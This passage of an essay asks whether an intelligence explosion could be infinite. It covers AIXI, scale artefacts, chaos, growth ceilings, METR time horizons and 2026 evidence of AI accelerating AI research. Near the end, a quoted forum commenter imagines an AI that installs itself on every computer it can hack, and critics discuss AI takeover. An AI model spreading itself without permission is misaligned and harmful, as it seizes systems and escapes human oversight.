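Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. They also proved that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as you like. Rewards in the distant future hardly affect the score, so a program could store AIXI's early moves in a table and look them up. But even if the agent can receive only two different signals at each step, a table covering 300 steps needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰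 entries. By Lloyd's estimate, that is more than the number of bits that all the matter and radiation in the observable universe could store.

The length of a program depends on the language you write it in, and Leike and Hutter also showed that a perverse choice of language can put an agent that does nothing almost at the top of the scale and AIXI almost at the bottom. They therefore called the measure "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simple environments altogether. These objections seriously undermine the ranking but don't affect the upper limit, since any set of weights that adds up to 1 or less keeps every score between 0 and 1.

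The ceiling is partly a convention, though, because it depends on the cap on rewards. Without the cap, some simple environments would give enormous rewards whatever the agent did, and even an agent that acted at random could have an infinite score. So the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't prove that intelligence has a limit. But once you have chosen the environments and their weights, one agent can be the best possible, whether you label its score 1, a million or infinity.

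AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a good deal about it. You wouldn't want AIXI to drive your car, for example, because it would have to learn about roads from scratch.

### How to make an infinity by changing the scale

Hutter used two games to show what a ceiling on intelligence looks like. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, the perfect strategy would be easy to learn, and nobody could play more intelligently than that. Computers could become a billion times faster without any intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but the search is far too long to finish. Hutter thought there might just be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect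 chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Chess programs can therefore keep improving for a very long time, but towards a fixed limit.

Suppose a chess program's score *I* rises at a constant rate from 0 to 1, the score for perfect play, over one year. This growth isn't explosive, but if you report *A* = 1/(1 − *I*) instead of *I*, the reported number goes to infinity at the end of the year. Because *A* satisfies *dA*/*dt* = *A*², its growth is hyperbolic, and a forecaster who plotted it could correctly predict the date of the singularity, which is when the program would start to play perfect chess.

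If a machine succeeds at each task with probability *I*, the same formula, 1/(1 − *I*), gives the average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first failure.

| Chance of success at each task | Average number of tasks up to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 100% | Infinite |

Engineers measure a machine's reliability with a similar figure, the mean time between failures. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord observed that this figure goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 percent, which is unusual but not paradoxical. A tic-tac-toe program simple enough for a schoolchild to write can play perfectly, which makes its mean time between losses infinite.

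Ord compared this with a puzzle about black holes. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the equations became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a *coordinate singularity*, an artefact of how they measured space and time. Similarly, longitude has no definite value at the North Pole, although the ice there is ordinary. The singularity at the centre of the black hole, by contrast, remained whatever coordinates physicists used.

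Many changes of scale don't have this effect. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent, so steady progress in ratings is exponential progress in odds. But if either the rating or the odds go to infinity, so does the other. Ord calls such measures *similar*, and forecasters who disagree over which of them to use should still agree on whether a singularity is coming. The effect arises when one measure has a natural maximum, such as 100 percent, and the other doesn't.

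Hutter preferred the original scale for chess because a program with a score of 1 is a thousand times better than one with a score of 0.001, but not infinitely better. The stretched scale also has merit, because a machine that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent fails a tenth as often, which can matter far more than the small change in its score suggests. Hutter acknowledged that among agents close to AIXI's level, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power. But the stretched scale reaches infinity at a level of ability that we can describe exactly and that cannot be improved on.

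### What an infinite time horizon would show

A widely used measure of AI progress could in theory go to infinity in this way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve to each AI system's results to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the system's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An AI with a four-hour horizon has even odds of completing tasks that take a human expert four hours, however quickly the AI does them. This doesn't mean that it can work alone for four hours. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months.

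A system with an infinite horizon would have a better than 50 percent chance of success at tasks of any length. Ord takes this to mean perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. That is slightly too strong, because a system that succeeded 60 percent of the time at every length would also have an infinite 50 percent horizon. Either system could still lack abilities that the test doesn't measure, such as creativity or the ability to learn on the job or from only a few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

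The measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that a similar analysis based on chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. Equal multiples of the horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

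Nobody could observe an infinite horizon, since METR would need endless tasks and, as Ord remarks, immortal people to attempt them. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models did worse on the judgement tasks. When asked to design new evaluations for METR, they produced none that its staff considered useful. A system could keep extending its horizon in software and still do poorly at work like this.

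A machine that could handle software projects of any length would change the economy, whatever its other weaknesses. But its infinite score would reflect only its reliability. Ord also points out that the time horizon measures a duration, so even an infinite one wouldn't by itself shorten the rounds of recursive self-improvement.

### Why infinite speed isn't infinite intelligence

Infinite computing speed is more likely to be a meaningful idea. Hutter asked what would happen if computing speed became infinite, and found that the answer depends on what the extra speed is used for.

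If a society of simulated people lives in a simulated world, and a faster computer speeds up both by the same amount, the only change the people notice is that the universe outside seems to slow down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, their entire endless future fits into a finite time on our clocks, and the outside universe seems to them to stop. This is a full speed singularity, but it does not make any of the inhabitants more intelligent.

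The computer could instead add inhabitants without speeding up any of them. The society as a whole might then become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter saw no clear evidence that groups make better decisions as they grow.

Speeding up one agent while its surroundings stay the same looks more promising, because the agent can think for longer before each action. In chess, this helps until the agent plays perfectly. In most other settings, the agent also needs information, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn from a fixed amount of information by thinking longer. Many AI programs stop improving long before they reach the best possible decisions, however much computing power they get. AIXI is an exception, because with infinite computing power it would make the best available decision in any situation. Infinite speed could therefore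 give an agent the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, which is below 1.

It isn't clear that anyone would notice an intelligence singularity. Hutter suggested that the simulated society might look like random noise to people outside, because perfectly compressed information does. The people inside might feel that nothing had changed. He asked whether an intelligence explosion that neither group experiences has really happened. It could have, since many real events go unnoticed, but anyone who says so needs to specify what became infinite. If it was speed or reliability, the forecast has a clear meaning but isn't about intelligence. If it was intelligence itself, the forecast still has no definite meaning, because nobody has given a scale on which infinite intelligence would mean an ability beyond the best possible one.

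### What a perfect reasoner couldn't know

"Knows everything" has a clearer meaning than "infinitely intelligent", and for a computer it leads to a contradiction. Suppose a program could correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop. You could then copy it into a larger program that uses it to predict whether the larger program itself will stop. If the larger program is written to run forever when the prediction is that it will stop, and to stop otherwise, the prediction is always wrong. This is the idea behind Turing's proof that no such program can exist.

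Even an infinitely fast computer would have a limit of this kind. A Zeno machine, which completes infinitely many steps in a finite time, could determine whether any ordinary program halts. But the same argument shows that no Zeno machine could determine, for every Zeno machine, whether it halts.

In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye extends the point with Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, any interesting question about what they do. Raye concludes that one superintelligence could understand another only by simulating it. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program. Engineers already prove useful facts about particular programs without running them, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same for many more.

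Other things are unknowable for physical reasons. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, considers a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, *L*, are 5 centimetres. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its predicted position, it hits a different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next disc, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, or 5.

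If you could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the error would be

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres

This is more than the radius of a disc, so you could no longer tell whether the ball would hit the next disc or miss it. More intelligence wouldn't help, and greater precision would help only a little. Someone who placed the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about four bounces, so a millionfold gain in precision adds only eight more. Quantum mechanics limits any further gain, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

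Predicting the hundredth bounce involves no contradiction, since with infinitely precise measurements it would be a geometry problem. The claim that a machine could do it is therefore meaningful but, as far as we know, false.

Chaos firmly limits what a machine can foresee, but it limits what the machine can achieve much less. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that a careless version of the argument from chaos would also show that people can't plan anything. It adds that we can sometimes control what we can't predict. For example, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, averages are often predictable even when single events aren't, and a superintelligence might estimate them better than we do. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a given day next July, but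 we can safely expect the month to be warmer than January. Heninger describes professional pinball players who catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table.

A perfect reasoner would also need to do experiments. Suppose that people who take a certain drug recover more often than people who don't. The drug may be curing them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Medical records can fit both explanations equally well, however many you collect, and telling them apart may take a trial. Raye imagines a superintelligence in a sealed room with all the data humanity has ever gathered, and argues that it would eventually have to leave the room. It would learn far more from the data than we have, but some questions would remain open until somebody ran an experiment and waited for the result.

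Much of the past is out of reach as well. Raye writes that entropy has destroyed most of the historical record. If quantum mechanics never loses information, as Tipler's argument assumes, the record still exists in the motions of countless particles, but some of it left Earth long ago as light, which no machine can catch up with.

### Games that can't be won

Knowing everything that can be known wouldn't guarantee success. If you play rock-paper-scissors against someone who chooses each move by rolling a die, you win a third of the time on average, whatever your strategy. A perfect chess player with only a king left will normally lose to a competent amateur who still has a queen. An agent guessing how many heads two fair coins will show, without seeing or influencing the tosses, does best by always guessing one, and that guess is wrong half the time.

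Legg and Hutter gave a grimmer example. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every time you say yes, you get the note. When you say yes to the thirteenth, as any sensible person would by then, the stranger shoots you, having planned to all along. Somebody too dim to spot the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter wanted to show that intelligence means choosing the action most likely to succeed given what you know, whether or not it does succeed.

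The claim that a being "can do anything" faces an old puzzle. Could an all-powerful being create a stone so heavy that it couldn't lift it? Whether the answer is yes or no, there is something the being can't do. The usual reply goes back at least to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who held that an all-powerful being can do whatever doesn't involve a contradiction. "A stone that an all-powerful being can't lift" is a contradiction, so being unable to make one is not a weakness. "Can do anything" therefore contradicts itself if taken completely literally, but it is at least consistent on Aquinas's definition.

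Even that definition sets far too high a standard for a machine. Travelling faster than light, for example, is logically possible, but the laws of physics apparently rule it out. At most, a machine could do anything those laws allow with the matter, energy and time available to it. This is a meaningful description, and a machine that fitted it would be extraordinarily powerful, but its power would be finite. Its power would also depend on what other agents were doing. If two such machines tried to use the same star for incompatible purposes, at least one of them would fail.

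## How far could intelligence grow without becoming infinite?

A machine with finite intelligence could still change the world beyond recognition. Hutter made this point about a planet of computronium, and a rough calculation supports it. At Lloyd's figure of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms could perform about 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations per second, compared with about 10²² for a one-gigawatt data centre today.

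The planet could never get rid of the heat from that much computing. But computers that gave off 4 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 20 times humanity's present energy use, would produce only a thousandth of the heat needed to bring the surface to boiling point. With chips near Landauer's minimum, they could perform about 10³⁴ operations a second. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the higher figure, that is equivalent to 10¹⁸ brains, or more than a hundred million for every person alive.

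Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and a hundred million ordinary minds may not be equivalent to one superhuman mind. But even if the result is a million times too high, the machine could still run more than a hundred artificial workers for each person, so the fact that it was finite would matter little to the people living alongside it.

### Where growth might stop

An intelligence explosion might never get near that level. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit on what intelligence itself can achieve, since even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments and can lose an unfair game.

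A given amount of resources limits how intelligent a mind can be. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A mind with the resources of the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than a mind with one star, but it would take a very long time to build. If a machine spreads outwards at a steady speed, the matter it can reach grows with the cube of the elapsed time, so it doubles each time the elapsed time grows by 26 percent. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the one before, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling is faster. After a hundred years of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after ten thousand years it takes 2,600.

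The technology in use sets two lower limits. The best possible silicon chip might be only 200 times as efficient as today's, although physics allows about three million times today's efficiency. The best possible neural network may also use computing power much less efficiently than some other kind of program would.

Training data may set another limit. Much of what skilled people know isn't written down, either because they can't put it into words or because it concerns a particular workplace. Feedback is a related difficulty, because much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Where no such check exists, Ord thinks performance may level off, even with unlimited computing power.

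Finally, an explosion may stall early because of some weakness in the AI that starts it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, gives an example in which the first AI researchers find ways to double the performance of the next generation, but that generation finds only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. If each gain is half the one before, performance never reaches five times its starting level, however many generations follow.

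An intelligence explosion stops at the lowest limit it can't get past. An AI could design something better than silicon, but only if it became capable enough to do so before it stalled. Growth can also stop because a system becomes too large or complicated to improve. In Ord's model, the speed of improvement is *f*(*A*) − *g*(*A*), where *f* is the feedback that drives growth and *g* is a drag that starts near zero. Growth ends at the level where *g* equals *f*. A software project can reach this point when its programmers spend all their time repairing the side effects of earlier changes, even though much better software is possible.

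So an intelligence explosion could stop far short of perfection, and different explosions could stop at different levels. Ord points out that people who discuss recursive self-improvement sometimes assume it would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks an explosion might meet two limits in turn, one on how short a round of improvement can get and then one on capability. This would give it four phases:

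1. Capability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, the curve becomes a straight line.

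To illustrate the last three phases, suppose every round doubles capability. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, until rounds reach a minimum of four weeks. Without that minimum, capability would become infinite after five years. With the minimum, the faster-than-exponential phase ends after about four years and eight months, when capability has grown 4,096-fold. Capability then grows about 8,000-fold a year. If the ceiling is a trillion times the starting level, the machine reaches it roughly two years later.

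In this example, the phase that looks like a singularity lasts more than twice as long as the machine-speed phase but accounts for only 12 of the 40 doublings. The result depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling were only a thousand times the starting level, capability would plateau before the rounds shortened to four weeks, and the machine-speed phase would never happen.

### Are people already near the top?

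Some critics suspect that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed this objection as the possibility of limits in intelligence space, the range of all possible minds. He accepted that physics and the theory of computation may impose such limits, but he saw little reason to think that people are near them. Evolution produced human intelligence only recently, he argued, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that were already the maximum.

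Chalmers argued that we should expect minds as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A limit on intelligence would rule out such minds only if it were below their level, so he could accept a limit and still expect superintelligence.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two further reasons to think that intelligence could grow well past the human level. The first is that people do science with a general ability that evolved for survival, not for research. The second is that the best researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, although human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education. If small differences between brains can matter that much, human intelligence is probably not at a plateau. The productivity evidence is suggestive at best, because productivity also depends on luck, funding and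 good colleagues.

The argument from evolution seems strong for intelligence in general, but it doesn't apply to every task, since people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. It also doesn't show that AI can reach higher levels of intelligence. Chalmers treated that question separately and considered several other obstacles, including diminishing returns, which are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's later case against the Singularity. Hutter agreed with Chalmers that the most likely obstacle was disinclination, meaning that people or machines might choose not to go ahead, though neither thought even this very likely.

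### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a finite forecast, arguing that advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, it compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. On that timeline, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

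Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run AI models grows 2.5-fold and each unit of it does ten times as much as it did the year before. AI's growth makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the research, but that share rises quickly. If AI contributed 1 percent as much as people did in one year, it would contribute about a quarter as much the next year and about six times as much the year after that.

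New ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work, so ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the effort. The paper calculates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. It raises this estimate to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It then considers two scenarios for the ten years after AI research effort matches human research effort.

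| Growth over ten years | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10⁷-fold | 10¹⁴-fold |

Even the conservative scenario exceeds the stricter requirement by a factor of a thousand. The aggressive one assumes a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without more chips. The paper gives a roughly even chance that such a loop would speed up progress, and says that it would have to level off eventually. That level could be very high, since by one rough measure people learn 100,000 times more efficiently than today's language models.

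These forecasts are well within the laws of physics. The aggressive scenario needs 10,000 times today's computing power for running AI, while Forethought estimated the physical room for growth at a factor of about 10²⁰. Their assumptions about research are more doubtful, because having 10,000 times as many AI researchers doesn't make cells grow faster or patients recover sooner. The paper argues that average progress is what matters, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slower fields, and that AI could design far better experiments. That is a reasonable defence of the claim about average progress, but new drugs could still be slow to arrive.

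A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and Ord notes that this doesn't require an unusual growth curve. If AI simply made research run ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

### Two kinds of economic explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of explosive growth. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date. Only the stronger kind, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, fits the infinite version of the Singularity.

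The milder kind can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. Output is then

*Y* = *AK*

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines. If people always invest the same share of output in new machines, the growth rate of *K* is proportional to *A*, so it rises as technology improves. Suppose that the stock of machines grows by 3 percent a year at first and technology improves by 2 percent a year. After a century, the stock grows by about 22 percent a year, and after two centuries by more than 150 percent. Its growth is doubly exponential, as in the equation that Kurzweil preferred.

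The stronger kind can occur if machines also do the research. More machines then speed up technological progress, which raises output and pays for still more machines. In the equations, this feedback can make output infinite on a definite date. In reality, the time taken by each round of improvement would have to shrink towards zero, by Ord's theorem.

Hutter's paper also reports a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson of very fast but finite growth. Hanson estimated that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. He argued that if superhuman machines cause a similar jump in growth, the economy might double every month or even every week.

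That pace could not last long on Earth. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If energy use grew in proportion, waste heat would heat the planet's surface to boiling point within 15 months. The economy would soon have to use energy far more efficiently, move into space or slow down, even though its growth is only exponential.

### Is progress speeding up?

Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that AI progress has accelerated, though the cause is disputed. Some of this evidence is in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) published the company's record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is the logarithm of its *perplexity*. A model that typically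 gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pachocki argued that this ability to predict is the main source of intelligence in modern AI, and that other techniques mostly put it to use.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and by about 17 percent a year after it.

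The sudden change may partly reflect how OpenAI made the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that the code sample was small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces.

Another explanation doesn't involve recursive self-improvement. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep part of the line should soon flatten, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is driving the change. We have less than a year of data since the change, which is too little to tell.

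Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

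None of this bears on the infinite version, because the loss can't fall below zero. A model with zero loss would predict every piece of text with certainty. The real minimum is higher, since code contains unpredictable things, such as random passwords. You could make the curve go to infinity by plotting one divided by the gap between the loss and its minimum, but that infinity would also come from a change of scale.

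#### From a speed-up to a forecast

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

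The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based a new forecast largely on this assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November, even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

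They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

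Only the first of these methods allows for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. The others extend existing trends, so the forecast of superhuman AI researchers within about two years depends on the recent pace continuing, not on an intelligence explosion. The group warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

The recent pace may have a simpler cause: reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, so its models may have had the same one-off boost later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits this explanation. Three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models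 appeared. The fourth, which gives models few attempts and no outside tools, followed a single straight line. METR's view is partly compatible with this, since it thought causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Whichever explanation is right, a 1.7-fold speed-up is a finite change over a limited period, and the forecasts concern levels of ability that a finite machine could reach. The data would fit a curve that levels off in 2028 as well as one that goes to infinity.

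The data are more informative about a finite explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered them strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. An explosion requires the feedback loop to keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. More capable AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce still more capable AI. Davidson thought the first link had turned out much stronger than expected, but the second was less certain. Research had roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments. This ruled out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow research later.

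## Does refuting the infinite version count against the milder ones?

Showing that no machine can become infinitely intelligent does little to weaken forecasts of a large but finite intelligence explosion, because few of those forecasts depended on infinity. Some arguments against the infinite version also weaken the milder ones, because they count against the feedback that both require.

### How much probability disappears

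Call the infinite version S and a milder claim W. Suppose S means that AI improving AI produces infinite intelligence by 2100, and W means that it raises machine intelligence at least a thousandfold by then. Infinity is more than a thousand, so S is one way for W to come true. If S turns out to be impossible, the probability of W becomes

P(W given not S) = (P(W) − P(S)) / (1 − P(S))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 equally likely futures. Ten contain an infinite machine, 190 contain an explosion that stops at a finite level, and 800 contain neither. S has a probability of 1 percent and W has a probability of 20 percent. Removing the ten impossible futures leaves 190 out of 990, so W falls to 19.2 percent. The narrower claim that an explosion will happen and then stop becomes slightly more likely, rising from 19 percent to 19.2 percent.

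Evidence against the mechanism lowers the probability of W far more than refuting the infinite version does. Suppose researchers find that each improvement in AI contributes surprisingly little to the next, and that they would find this in 80 percent of the futures without an explosion but only 40 percent of those with one. Then 640 of the 800 futures without an explosion fit the evidence, as do 80 of the 200 with one. The probability of W drops from 20 percent to 80 out of 720, or 11.1 percent.

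Refuting S would matter more to someone who expected an explosion mainly because they expected an infinite one. If 150 of the 200 explosions were infinite, ruling those out would leave 50 explosions among the remaining 850 futures, or 5.9 percent. But people who model explosions rarely seem to expect one mainly for that reason.

The formula also fails if S doesn't imply W, which can happen when the two forecasts involve different dates or routes. Tipler's infinite computer appears at the end of a collapsing universe and doesn't require an intelligence explosion this century, so his wrong prediction about the Higgs boson has no bearing on what AI will do by 2100. If S and W are independent, ruling out S leaves the probability of W unchanged at 20 percent.

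A single argument can count against both versions if they share a condition. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. In that model, progress either keeps accelerating and reaches infinity at a definite date, or does neither. Evidence that research yields too little improvement to sustain acceleration would therefore undermine both forecasts. A ceiling on capability, or a minimum time for each round of improvement, would rule out only the infinite version.

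### Where critics and defenders draw the line

Several well-known critics of the Singularity accept one of its milder versions. The computer scientist Nick Szabo called the Singularity incoherent and basically religious, and he expects every curve that looks exponential to bend into an S as it nears physical limits. But he grants that growth may be faster than exponential for a time, and that computers that help improve computers may speed up the economy. He mainly doubts that the result will be one general intelligence, because he expects specialised machines to beat it in the marketplace.

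In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI without runaway growth. He predicted that machines would pass the human level within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of the improvement. He defined the Singularity as exponential growth in intelligence, so his objections concern an intelligence explosion that stays finite.

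One of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had not helped improve deep learning. That was a fair description in 2016, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions that by 2022 an AI system had designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The evidence from Anthropic in the last section suggests that AI now speeds up AI research more generally.

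The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected even the milder versions. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he listed five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover, including that "Intelligence can be expanded without limit." He saw no evidence for this, since no known physical quantity is infinite, and asked why people couldn't already be at the maximum. Some believers did assume that intelligence has no limit, such as the young Yudkowsky, who saw no argument for sharp limits, but a takeover doesn't require unlimited intelligence.

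*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in reply, conceded that intelligence can't be infinite and that its growth may not be exponential, but argued that AI could be dangerous without either. An AI would only have to be better than people at the skills that let it predict and influence the world, and even steady progress could become too fast for us to follow.

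The post also gave biological reasons to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum possible. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on very little energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. Computers don't share these limits, so a better thinking machine seems possible, though we can't infer from this how soon anyone could build one.

Kelly's better objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, and no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. "Smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning until someone lists the abilities that count. This objection applies to every version of the Singularity, including the mildest. But a machine could be dangerous if it surpassed humans at only a fairly short list of abilities.

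The LessWrong post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* assumes that Landauer's limit holds and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, and concludes that progress will probably slow "before a singularity is reached". A commenter replied that these assumptions only show that progress will slow at some point. The commenter added that if "singularity" meant "literally diverging to infinity", a much simpler argument would do, because the universe is finite.

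The commenter then described what would count as "definitely the singularity". Within a week, an AI improves itself until it can beat people in every intellectual field as soundly as the program AlphaZero beats them at chess. It costs a dollar an hour to run and has installed itself on every computer it can hack. All of this could happen even if the improvement stopped after ten doublings beyond the human level, a factor of about a thousand. Another commenter wondered why it would matter to a person that a machine was only a million times smarter rather than a billion.

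The post's author answered that we don't know whether anything much more intelligent than a person can exist. Intelligence might rise a thousandfold, or it might level off just above the highest human IQs. That is a real objection to the finite version, but only evidence about the limits of intelligence can support it, and energy costs aren't such evidence. A brain uses only a few hundred dollars' worth of energy in its first twenty years, so human-level intelligence needn't be expensive to run. The author objected that this leaves out the millions of years of evolution that designed the brain. But the design fits into about 700 megabytes of DNA, and copying it costs almost nothing.

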